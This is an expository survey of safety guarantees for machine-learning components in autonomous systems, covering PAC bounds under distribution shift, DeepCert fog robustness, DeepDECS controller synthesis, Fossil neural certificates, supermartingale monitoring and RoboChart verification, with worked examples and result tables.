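*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) covers systems whose equations of motion are known but whose random disturbances follow an unknown distribution. Engineers can use samples of the disturbances to bound the probability that such a system stays safe for a limited time. Risk accumulates over longer periods, so a system that stays safe with probability 0.999 at each step has only about a 5% chance of staying safe for 3,000 steps.

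*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) avoids this build-up by using a core set of states from which the system never becomes unsafe. From certain other states, the probability of staying safe forever is at least (1 − ε)^K, where K does not grow with time. If ε is one in a thousand and K is 10, this bound is about 99%. The samples must still come from the same distribution as the later disturbances.

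*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a paper on how much computation a model should use for each answer, describes its certificate as "distribution-free but not assumption-free". If the data distribution later shifts, the guarantee still applies only to the distribution that supplied the calibration data.

A learned controller can itself shift the conditions it operates in. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) tests certificates for a tool that decides which possible equipment failures in a power grid need a full check. The certificates were meant to ensure that at most 15% of the cases the tool skipped were dangerous. This limit held on one simulated grid. On two others, the controller pushed the grid into a more stressed state, and 50% to 86% of the skipped cases were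 dangerous.

Whether developers can repair a guarantee depends on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that may decline to answer, including one that sorts users' requests. When requests outside that system's scope rose to 30% of the total, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix brought accuracy back to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests.

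The problem is worse when the right answers change but the inputs look the same, because the inputs then show no sign of the change. With a 5% change, recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy to 91%, but the system then gave only about half as many answers. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined to answer anything. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

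In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) allow in advance for a shift between the training data and the real world. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a controller's loss, a measure of how badly it behaves, changes by at most L per unit of movement, its average loss can rise by at most L times that distance. This is the same idea as the slope limits in Oxford's verifiers. The calculation is practical for linear systems, but someone still has to specify how far the real world may lie from the training data.

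*Audited Selective Verification* calibrates on a fresh sample from the grid as the controller now runs it, so it doesn't have to estimate the shift. Under the zero-failure rule, supporting a limit of one failure in a thousand would require another 2,995 clean tests each time conditions changed.

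## York's DeepCert and DeepDECS: from fog in an image to the action of a vehicle

Fog can greatly change most of the pixels in a picture and still leave a road sign readable. As with the brightened digit earlier, a region large enough to include the foggy picture would also include pictures that no longer show the sign. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that measures of local robustness are mathematically convenient but "can lose semantic meaning", and they consider that meaning crucial for safety.

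Researchers at York had already built an alternative with colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the region around an image with the series of images that increasingly thick fog would produce.

### Fog as a formula

DeepCert's formula for fog, which the team calls haze, changes each pixel value x to

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C,

where C is the colour of the fog and ε is its strength. At ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a plain square of colour C. In a colour picture the formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

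The two-ReLU network from earlier shows how different this is from local robustness. Its output is the size of the difference between its two inputs. Suppose it detects an edge when the output is above 0.1, and the inputs are two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4. Fog multiplies their difference by 1 − ε, so the output is 0.2 × (1 − ε), and the network detects the edge whenever ε is below 0.5. At 0.5, white fog changes the pixels to 0.8 and 0.7, shifts of 0.2 and 0.3. But moving the two values just 0.05 each toward each other would also make the edge disappear. An engineer who knew only that the network tolerates changes smaller than 0.05 would greatly underestimate how much fog it can withstand.

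For a larger network, DeepCert passes the problem to Marabou, a complete verifier that can use Reluplex's procedure. Marabou looks for a solution to four constraints:

- The strength ε lies between 0 and a limit p.
- Every input pixel has the value that the fog formula gives it.
- The network's scores follow from those pixels.
- Some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

If there is no solution, the network labels the picture correctly at every strength up to p. DeepCert then tries other values of p, halving the range each time, to narrow down the lowest strength that causes a mistake.

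The original picture and the fog colour are fixed, so only ε can vary. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and an ordinary robustness check lets them all vary independently. Under fog, they all change linearly with ε, which a verifier for ReLU networks can handle.

DeepCert also has formulas for blur and contrast. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with ε controlling how far the average spreads. The contrast formula is (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1, which makes dark areas darker and bright areas brighter. Paterson and colleagues encoded only the fog formula in Marabou and studied the other two by testing. They could have encoded contrast too, because with t = 1/(1 − ε) its formula becomes 0.5 + t(x − 0.5), which is linear in t. Blur is harder to encode because its weights come from a bell curve.

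### Fog tests and fog proofs

The team trained six networks on seven classes of German speed-limit signs, and six more on CIFAR-10. Each set had two small ReLU networks, two larger ones and two convolutional networks, the standard design for pictures. The small networks classified 82% and 85% of clear sign pictures correctly, and the convolutional ones 99% and 98%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 49% and 47% for the small networks, and 84% and 85% for the convolutional ones.

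Testing is quick enough to cover all twelve networks, and it showed that the best network on clear pictures may not be the best in bad weather. The most accurate sign network became less accurate than its twin above a fog strength of about 0.7, and the twin was also better when contrast changed. Another network did fairly well in fog but poorly when contrast changed. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle with a fog sensor could switch networks as the fog thickened.

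A curve of accuracy against fog can be misleading. Fog seemed to have almost no effect on how both convolutional networks classified signs in one of the seven classes. This is because both networks also assign a plain fog-coloured square to that class, so they would classify those signs correctly even if the fog hid them completely.

The formal checks covered only the small ReLU networks, with 30 pictures for each data set. For the signs, the team also measured ordinary local robustness ("any pixels" in the table). For four of the signs, the table gives the smallest change that caused a mistake. On its scale, 1 is the full range from black to white or the thickest fog.

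| Picture | Network 1A, any pixels | Network 1A, fog | Network 1B, any pixels | Network 1B, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.830 | 0.010 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |

For pictures 4 and 52, network 1B is more robust to arbitrary changes, but 1A tolerates more fog. For picture 114, the two are equally robust to arbitrary changes, but 1A tolerates twice as much fog. Local robustness is therefore not a reliable guide to which of these networks tolerates more fog. The limits for arbitrary changes are also tiny, since a shift of 0.002 is half a grey level.

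Testing and proof gave the same fog limit for all 30 signs. On CIFAR-10 they gave different limits for one picture of a truck. Testing found the first mistake at a strength of 0.365, where the network classified the truck as a bird. Marabou found one at 0.0723, where the network classified it as a car. The network was still wrong at 0.15 but right again at 0.18.

The test version missed this band because of how it searches. It starts at a strength of 0.5, moves down if the label is wrong and up if it is right, and repeats this with ever smaller steps. To end at 0.365, it must have found a wrong label at 0.5 and a correct one at 0.25, after which it tested only strengths above 0.25. A formal check at 0.25 covers every strength from 0 to 0.25, so it finds the mistake in that range and the search continues downwards. The two versions disagreed on only one picture in 60, but testing overstated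 the safe limit for that picture fivefold.

### Real fog

A DeepCert proof covers one picture, one network and the fog formula. Like a DLV verdict, it applies to a single decision and not to the next sign the camera sees. In the study, only the least accurate networks had proofs, and those accurate enough to be useful had only test results.

The formula is a rough model because it adds the same haze to the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze requires complex models and describe ε as a proxy for density. To use a limit of 0.6, an engineer would have to find out what visibility in metres it corresponds to for a given camera, as a York safety case for a stop-sign detector would require. Even so, a limit on fog is better than a limit on arbitrary pixel changes, because people can compare the formula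 with photographs of fog and improve it.

### From the network to the vehicle

However well a developer chooses the network, a vehicle will sometimes meet conditions in which it makes mistakes, and the vehicle still has to act. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, therefore try to prove a property of the system that uses the network. Their method, DeepDECS, designs a controller that takes the network's mistakes into account. It has four steps:

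1. Engineers run one or more checks on every input in a test set and sort the inputs by the results. One check gives two groups, pass and fail, and n checks give up to 2^n.
2. In each group they count how often the network mistakes one situation for another.
3. They describe the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. An engineer first writes the chain as if perception were perfect, which takes a few hours for a small or medium-sized system. A program then adds the measured error rates.
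4. A search tries different settings of the controller. For each one, a model checker calculates the probability that the system meets its requirements. The search keeps the settings that meet them and that offer the best trade-offs, for example between safety and speed.

In use, the vehicle runs the same checks on each live input, and the controller responds to both the network's output and the check results.

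The model checker is usually PRISM, which Kwiatkowska developed with Gethin Norman and David Parker. PRISM works from the chain's equations, so it can handle a loop of any length. Suppose a robot looks around and then moves off safely with probability s, collides with probability c, or waits and looks again. If P is its chance of eventually moving off safely, then P = s + (1 − s − c)·P, which gives P = s/(s + c). The network appears in the chain only as a table of error rates, so its size doesn't affect this calculation.

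Calinescu and colleagues call both of their checks verification, but only the second involves a proof. The first passes an input if the network's confidence, after a correction that makes it more realistic, is at least 80%. The second uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and passes an input if this limit proves the network robust within a distance of 0.05 from that input. Neither check shows that the network's answer is right. DeepDECS only needs inputs that pass to have a different error rate from inputs that fail, and it measures that difference. York's own complaint about local robustness therefore doesn't apply here, since the property doesn't have to be meaningful for safety as long as it helps to predict mistakes.

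### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle's classifier errs on 10% of inputs. A robustness check passes 70% of inputs, and the classifier errs on 2% of those, which accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the 10% error rate. The other 8.6 points come from the 30% of inputs that fail the check, so the classifier errs on about 29% of them.

Suppose a trip has 20 stages, each with one independent classification. At full speed a stage takes 10 seconds, and an error leads to a collision one time in ten. At low speed it takes 20 seconds, and an error leads to a collision one time in a hundred. At least 95% of trips must have no collision.

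| Controller | Trips without a collision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Always drives at full speed | 81.8% | 200 seconds |
| Always drives slowly | 98.0% | 400 seconds |
| Drives slowly on a random 83% of stages | 95.1% | 366 seconds |
| Drives slowly when the check fails | 95.6% | 260 seconds |

The last controller meets the requirement in much less time than the other two that meet it, because it slows down where most of the errors are. All four rows use the same classifier.

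Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can always ignore the check. Even a check that was always wrong would be useful, because the controller could reverse its result. But the theorem assumes that the error rates are exact. In practice, each new check divides the same test data into smaller groups, which makes the measured rates less certain.

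### A robot and a driver

In the first case study, a robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. Its network takes five numbers describing the other machine's position and movement, and predicts whether the two are on a collision course. Calinescu and colleagues give these results for the confidence check on 49,000 simulated encounters:

| True situation | Check | Network predicts a collision | Network predicts no collision | Correct |
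|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 | 93% |
| Collision course | failed | 2,786 | 353 | 89% |
| No collision course | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 | 95% |
| No collision course | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 | 50% |

(Elsewhere they describe the test set as a fifth of 20,000 points, half of them collisions, which does not match these counts.)

The check helps most with false alarms, whose rate is 5% when the input passes and 50% when it fails. In the Markov chain, another machine is nearby 80% of the time, and a quarter of these encounters are on a collision course. Under these assumptions, a prediction of "no collision" is wrong about 2% of the time if the input passed the check and about 10% of the time if it failed. After such a prediction, a controller can therefore set off if the input passed and sometimes wait if it failed.

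With one check, the controller's four settings are its probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. Calinescu and colleagues tried all 14,641 controllers with these probabilities set in steps of 0.1, and kept those that avoided a collision with probability at least 0.9. They state this requirement for a whole journey, but the chain covers only the trip from one waypoint to the next. If the robot had a 0.9 chance of avoiding a collision on each of ten trips, it would avoid collisions on only about 35% of journeys. They assume that collisions in this setting are not catastrophic.

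The second case study concerns a self-driving car whose driver may have to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts, including no alert. Over 45 minutes, it has to keep the expected risk below 100 and the expected nuisance below 6,000, on scales that the team defined. There were too many possible controllers to test them all, so a genetic algorithm searched for good ones. The search may have missed the best controller, but PRISM checked each candidate against the requirements.

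In an earlier version of the work, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues measured how far the resulting trade-offs were from those possible with perfect perception. Smaller numbers are better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300.16 |
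| Confidence | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

In each case, one check brought most of the improvement, but it was not the same check in both. Finding the robot's controllers took less than an hour on a laptop, and the driver study took five hours on five processors. Checking a live input took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds.

For comparison, the team also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. The actual performance of these controllers differed from what the model predicted, and in the driver study none of them was predicted to meet both limits. The earlier version also reports a simulated trial of the DeepDECS robot controllers, with journeys of up to 10,000 waypoints. The longer the journey, the closer the results came to the predictions. This supports the calculations, but the same simulator had supplied the data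 for the error rates, so the trial could not show whether those rates hold for a real robot.

### Where the error rates come from

PRISM's result is about the Markov chain, and it applies to the vehicle only if the numbers in the chain are right. DeepDECS treats the rates measured on the test set as the true probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues justify this with the law of large numbers, which guarantees only that the measured rates approach the true probabilities as the test set grows.

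In the invented example, suppose the developer measured the 2% error rate on 700 inputs that passed the check, 14 of which the classifier got wrong. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the true error rate is at most about 3.1%. If it were that high, 94.1% of trips would avoid a collision, and the controller would miss its 95% requirement even though the proof contained no mistake. A developer could guard against this by using the upper limit in the chain instead of the measured rate, but the vehicle would be slower.

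The chain also treats each new look as independent of the last. Fog that causes one false alarm will probably cause another five seconds later, so a real robot may wait much longer than the model predicts.

A more serious problem is that the rates may change. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that if the test set does not represent the conditions of use, DeepDECS may produce controllers that break their requirements. Their example is a vision system trained in summer and later used in snow. They claim a guarantee only for the conditions they assumed. They suggest monitoring the system and repeating the process with new data when conditions change.

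In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) of Zhejiang Sci-Tech University built such a monitor for a similar robot. Their example shows how badly a guarantee can fail without one. At first the network missed 5% of collision courses, and PRISM calculated that the controller had a 93.51% chance of avoiding a collision. After conditions changed, the network missed 92% of collision courses, and the same controller's chance fell to 78.78%, below the 80% for a robot that ignored the network and never waited.

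The robot's model also contains a mistake. If the robot waits for a machine on a collision course, looks again and finds that the machine has gone, the model still counts the next move as a collision. Calculating this way reproduces Fan and Lin's two figures exactly, and York's printed model defines a collision in the same way. Without the mistake, the figures would be 98.7% and 79.1%. The mistake understates the robot's safety, which is better than overstating it. PRISM could not have detected the mistake, because PRISM checks what follows from a model, not whether the model matches the robot.

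Fan and Lin's system regularly checks the network's accuracy on the latest 1,000 inputs. If it is below 90%, the system retrains the network, measures the error rates again and designs a new controller, while a second copy of the network keeps the robot running. They tested the system in simulations of about 150,000 movements, starting with a network trained on a tiny part of the possible inputs. When inputs came from the whole range, the robot avoided collisions 90.5% of the time with repairs and 78.6% without them. With a network that guessed at random, the robot avoided collisions 81.2% of the time but took longer.

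The repaired system only just met its 90% requirement, and only on average. Between a change in conditions and the next repair, the robot relies on a guarantee that no longer holds. The monitor also needs the right answers, which a simulator can supply. But when a real robot waits, there may be no way to tell whether it would have collided.

Other researchers build the possibility of change into the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error rates for each environmental condition, which would suit the example of summer and snow if data for both were available. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each measured probability with a range and has the model checker use the worst value in it. In the invented example, if the 2%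 error rate became a range from 1% to 4%, the guaranteed share of collision-free trips would fall from 95.6% to 92.9%, but the guarantee would hold for any rate in that range.

Peper and colleagues then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true rates lie within the ranges. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as a 90% probability that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, at least a 92.9% chance of a safe trip. Wider ranges raise the first probability and lower the second. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in tests on a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill and on an artificial navigation task. Engineers still need enough data from the new environment to calculate the first probability, which also depends partly on what they believed about that environment before collecting any data.

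## Proofs for learned controllers: Oxford's neural certificates and York's RoboChart

York's DeepDECS designs a vehicle's controller to account for mistakes in the vehicle's perception. In other machines the controller itself is a neural network, and it often takes a few numbers as input instead of a picture. A network that balances a pendulum, for example, may need only the pendulum's angle and speed.

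Proofs about learned systems come closest to Hoare's proofs about programs when the learned part is a controller. The property to prove can be a simple inequality, such as "the pendulum never tips past 60 degrees", whereas nobody can write down which pictures show a stop sign. The equations of motion give the next state for every state, much as a line of code does, and the controller acts repeatedly, like the body of a loop. Hoare used an invariant to prove his division program correct, and control engineers use a function of the state for the same purpose. Such a function is one kind of certificate, a mathematical object that anyone can check and whose existence implies that the property holds.

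### Three conditions for staying safe

Suppose a system moves from state x to state F(x), where F includes both the machine and its controller. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- *Start:* B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system may begin.
- *Unsafe:* B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- *Step:* whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(F(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

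If all three hold, B is at most 0 at the beginning and after every later step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The statement "B(x) ≤ 0" is an invariant in Hoare's sense. (For a machine that moves continuously, the step condition concerns the rate of change: B must be falling wherever it equals 0.)

For example, let x be a robot's distance from the middle of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step

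next x = 0.9x + u(x), with u(x) = −0.4·ReLU(x).

The 0.9 describes the plant, the engineers' word for the machine under control. The learned controller u is a network with a single ReLU. It pushes back when the robot is on the right and does nothing when the robot is on the left, so the next state is 0.5x if x is positive and 0.9x if x is negative. The robot starts with |x| at most 1, and any state with |x| at least 2 is unsafe.

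The function B(x) = |x| − 1.5 is a barrier certificate for this system. At the start |x| is at most 1, so B is at most −0.5. In an unsafe state |x| is at least 2, so B is at least 0.5. If B(x) ≤ 0, then |x| is at most 1.5, so in the next state |x| is at most 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and B is at most −0.15. B therefore never rises above 0, and the robot never reaches an unsafe state from any permitted start.

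If 0.9 is changed to 1.3 and the network stays the same, the step condition fails, because the next state from x = −1.5 is −1.95, where B is 0.45. A failed certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe, since some other function might work. No function can work here, because a robot that starts at −1 moves to −1.3, −1.69 and then −2.197, which is unsafe. The weights are the same in both cases, so the original certificate didn't prove a property of the network alone.

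The same certificate works for any plant factor between −0.6 and 1, so an engineer who knows only that the factor lies between 0.8 and 0.95 still has a proof. But if the true factor is 1.01, a robot that starts at −1 drifts out of its lane after 70 steps, so a 50-step test would miss the problem.

A Lyapunov function is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every path. Such a function proves that the system settles towards that point. In the original example, |x| is a Lyapunov function because it shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares a Lyapunov function to stored energy and identifies its counterpart in programming as a ranking function, which decreases at every step until the program stops. In Hoare's division program, the remainder r is a ranking function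 when y is positive. It drops by y on each pass through the loop and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end, which Hoare's own proof did not show.

### A network proposes and a solver checks

Engineers have usually constructed Lyapunov functions by hand, guided by the physics of the machine. Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford trains neural networks to find them. The group's tool, Fossil, first appeared in 2021, and Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, describe a much larger version. It works in a loop:

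1. The learner takes a finite sample of states and trains a small network to meet the conditions there. Its training penalty is zero where a condition holds and grows with the size of any violation.
2. An SMT solver receives the trained network and the plant's equations. It searches the entire region, not just the sample, for a state where a condition fails.
3. If the solver finds such a counterexample, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
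4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

In the lane example, suppose the sample contains only 0, 1 and 2. The learner might produce B(x) = x − 1.5, which meets every condition at those three points. The solver would then return a counterexample such as −2, which is unsafe although B is −3.5 there. With −2 added to the sample, the learner might next produce |x| − 1.5, which is a small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5. The solver would find no counterexample to this function.

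The network does not have to be trusted, because the argument from the three conditions to safety does not depend on where B came from. Similarly, anyone can check a guess that 8,633 is 89 × 97 by multiplying. If training goes badly, the solver rejects the candidate, and the only loss is time. A false proof would require a mistake in the solver, in how the programmer wrote down the conditions, or in the equations of the plant.

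The method is therefore sound, in the sense used for verifiers, but not complete. The loop may never finish, so Fossil stops after 25 rounds, or after 100 for the two properties that need a pair of certificates, and a run that reaches this limit proves nothing about the system. One of the three available solvers, dReal, also tolerates small numerical errors. When it checks stability, the user has to exclude a small disc around the resting point from the region, so the proof shows only that the system gets close to that point.

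Fossil can also train a controller and the certificate together. Traditional "control certificates" prove that a suitable action exists in every state, but the engineer must compute that action later. Edwards and colleagues instead prove the property for the system with a particular controller in place.

### What Fossil has proved

Edwards and colleagues tried 17 problems, running each one ten times with different random starting weights. The table gives results for some of the problems, with times averaged over the successful runs.

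| Property | State variables | Inputs set by the controller | Average time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at a resting point | 2 | 2 | 0.25 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| Settles there from every state in a given set | 3 | 3 | 42 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| Never enters an unsafe region | 3 | 1 | 12 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Never enters an unsafe region | 8 | none | 124 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| Reaches a goal and avoids an unsafe region on the way | 2 | 1 | 7 seconds | 10 of 10 |
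| Does the same, then stays near the goal for ever | 2 | 2 | 28 seconds | 10 of 10 |

These are full proofs over continuous regions and, for most of the properties, unlimited time, which the image experiments could not provide. But the systems are very small. No problem with a controller has more than three state variables, and each controller has one hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons. Checking generally takes longer than guessing. In the 42-second case, training took 0.03 seconds and the solver took nearly all the rest.

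In a longer case study, Fossil had to balance an upright pendulum with friction. The pendulum could start anywhere in a square from −2 to 2 in both angle (in radians) and speed. It had to stay within the square from −3 to 3, reach the square from −0.1 to 0.1, and then remain for ever in the square from −0.2 to 0.2. Fossil found a controller and the two certificates the property needs in 50 seconds. All the units in the controller's network were linear, so it amounted to an ordinary linear formula. The pendulum equations let one of the two inputs change the angle directly, without first changing the speed, which no motor can do. The proof is correct for those equations, but an engineer could not apply it to a real pendulum.

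The main alternative to certificates divides the continuous states into a finite number of cells and analyses the resulting graph. With 100 cells per variable, the eight-variable problem in the table would have 10^16 cells. Certificates avoid building that graph, but Abate still calls the need for solutions that scale "acute". He describes a method, developed with Rickard and Margellos, that drops the solver and uses the training samples to give a "probably approximately correct" statistical guarantee. This removes the slowest part of the loop, but the result is no longer certain, as it was with the solver.

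### Certificates for random systems

Wind, friction and sensor noise affect real machines unpredictably, so there may be no useful function that falls at every step. A supermartingale certificate only has to fall, or at least not rise, on average.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate the idea with a gambler who bets one coin at a time, wins with probability 0.51, loses with probability 0.49 and stops when broke. Let V(x) = (49/51)^x, where x is the number of coins. A win multiplies V by 49/51 and a loss multiplies it by 51/49, so on average V changes by a factor of

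0.51 × 49/51 + 0.49 × 51/49 = 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.

V therefore stays level on average. It is never negative, and it equals 1 when the gambler is broke. The chance of going broke can't be greater than V's starting value, because the average of V would then have to rise. That chance is at most 67% from 10 coins and 1.8% from 100 coins. In general, if V is never negative, does not rise on average inside a region and is at least 1 outside it, then the chance of ever leaving the region is at most V's starting value.

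This rule proves that something bad is unlikely. To prove that a system will probably reach a target, Abate and colleagues add a second certificate that measures progress. For example, suppose a gambler starts with 10 coins and the target is going broke. One certificate limits the chance that the gambler reaches 50 coins first. The other is 50 − x, where x is the number of coins. It falls by 0.02 per bet on average and cannot fall for ever, so the gambler must eventually reach 0 or 50. Together, the certificates prove that the gambler goes broke with probability at least 62%. Moving the upper limit from 50 to 200 coins raises this bound to 67.02%, close to the true probability of 67.03%. The same construction covers requirements about endless behaviour, such as visiting a region again and again.

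Their program uses a polynomial instead of a neural network, and the solver Z3 finds coefficients that meet the conditions. For the gambler, the program proved a probability of at least 38% in 9 seconds with a polynomial of degree 2. With degree 5, it proved a probability of at least 62% but took 88 seconds, which is a long time for a problem whose state is a single number.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, look for certificates in value functions, which developers of controllers often compute anyway. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards, the value of a state is the total reward the controller can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for ever once it reaches its goal, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. The value is 10 at the goal,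 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, which falls as the robot approaches the goal, as a certificate should.

Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, this works for a broad class of specifications if the controller meets the specification with probability 1 and some conditions on waiting times hold. They tested it on eight specifications in a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells. The certificates passed the check for all eight controllers that met their specification and failed for all eight that did not, and PRISM confirmed each result. But PRISM can already handle a maze of that size. The method would be most useful for large continuous systems, where a network would have to approximate the value, and they leave those experiments to future work.

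### Detecting a wrong model

All these proofs rely on equations for the plant. When those equations aren't available, developers can learn them from data. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes work that models the environment with a Bayesian neural network and bounds the probability that a controller reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle. The bound depends on how well the learned environment matches the real one.

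A developer can also watch for a mismatch while the machine runs, which is simple when there is no randomness. In the lane example with a true factor of 1.3, the robot moves from −1 to −1.3 and then to −1.69, where B is 0.19. The certificate requires B to stay at or below 0, so a monitor could raise an alarm at that point, one step before the robot becomes unsafe.

When a system behaves randomly, a single bad step doesn't show that the certificate's condition has failed. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, a paper with one Oxford author, solve this by having the monitor place bets. It starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the certificate's value will rise by more than the proof allows. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the monitor's wealth ever reaches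 20 is then at most one in 20, so raising an alarm at 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however long the machine runs.

In their example, a robot steps 0.01 towards a target three times in four and otherwise slips back by the same distance. Suppose the monitor always stakes 40% of its wealth. Under their scoring rule, a slip multiplies that wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. At the expected rate of slipping, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1. If the robot began to slip half the time, the monitor's wealth would typically reach 20 after about 40 steps.

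The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations, and the monitors missed many. When a standard controller's corrections were 5% too weak, the condition failed at every step, but the three monitors tested raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When the corrections were 20% too weak, all three raised an alarm in every run, usually after 1,300 to 2,300 observations. On 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates in altered conditions, the best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the others in about 11%. The best monitor gave more weight to past observations near the current state, which helps when the model is wrong in only part of the state space. An alarm also doesn't prove that the machine is unsafe, because a different certificate might still hold.

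### York's route through the software

A certificate covers a plant and the rule that controls it, but a robot's software does more than apply one rule. It reads sensors, switches between modes and reacts to a stop button. A requirement such as "no motor command follows a stop signal" concerns messages between components, and no property of a network's outputs can express it. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, note that existing neural network verifiers deal with one component at a time. They want to prove properties that may depend on all the components of the control software.

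Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock belong to York's RoboStar group, which develops RoboChart, a graphical language for designing robot software. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes how it works. An engineer draws a module, made up of a robotic platform and the controllers that interact with it, and specifies behaviour with state machines. Every diagram has an exact meaning in CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that communicate through events. The group's RoboTool software generates the CSP and passes it to the model checker FDR, or translates the diagram for PRISM.

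Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, a York doctoral thesis, adds controllers whose behaviour is a trained ReLU network and gives them a meaning in CSP too. The network then belongs to the same mathematical model as the rest of the software. The method for proving something about it has three steps:

1. The engineer starts from a design with a conventional controller. The controller must work in repeated cycles and have no memory, so anything it needs to know about the past has to arrive as an input. If no component fits this description, the engineer refines the design until one does.
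2. The engineer replaces that controller with a network.
3. A proof shows that the new software conforms to the old. Its behaviour must be behaviour that the old design allows, except that the values it outputs may differ by up to a fixed tolerance ε.

The old controller serves as the specification, as the conventional software did for the ACAS Xu networks. The proof combines two tools because neither suits the whole task. The proof assistant Isabelle handles general reasoning about the software, and Marabou, the verifier York used for fog, handles the network's arithmetic.

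Attala's case study is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to keep its balance. A network replaces its PID controller, a standard design that computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. If the conformance proof succeeds, any property of the old software that can tolerate differences of ε in the outputs also holds for the new version, so an engineer can rely on earlier analysis of the Segway's software.

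Attala chose Marabou after comparing six verification tools on a laptop. One test network, based on the implementation of a real robot, had two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 32 units. Marabou proved two properties of this network in 1.2 and 0.4 seconds on average. It proved a property of an ACAS Xu network in 131 seconds, compared with about 22 minutes for Reluplex, and no other tool proved all three properties. Faster methods that only bound the output often gave limits too loose to decide whether a property held. Control networks are small enough for complete verification, which is a large advantage over the image networks that DLV examined.

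Attala's thesis describes a fully automatic workflow as a goal. It defines how to translate network components into CSP and from there into Isabelle's logic, but leaves automating both steps to later work. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Cavalcanti, Foster and colleagues), presented at a NASA symposium in June 2025, describes a version of the technique with tool support, for software in which networks implement one or more of the controllers.

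### What each route proves and assumes

| | Oxford's certificates | York's RoboChart |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | a controller together with equations for the plant | control software that contains a network |
| Specification | a region to avoid or reach | the conventional controller that the network replaces |
| Conclusion | the system stays safe or reaches its goal, surely or with a stated probability | the outputs stay within ε of the old software's |
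| Must match reality | the equations, and any probabilities in them | the RoboChart model of the software |
| Does the checking | an SMT solver | Isabelle and Marabou |

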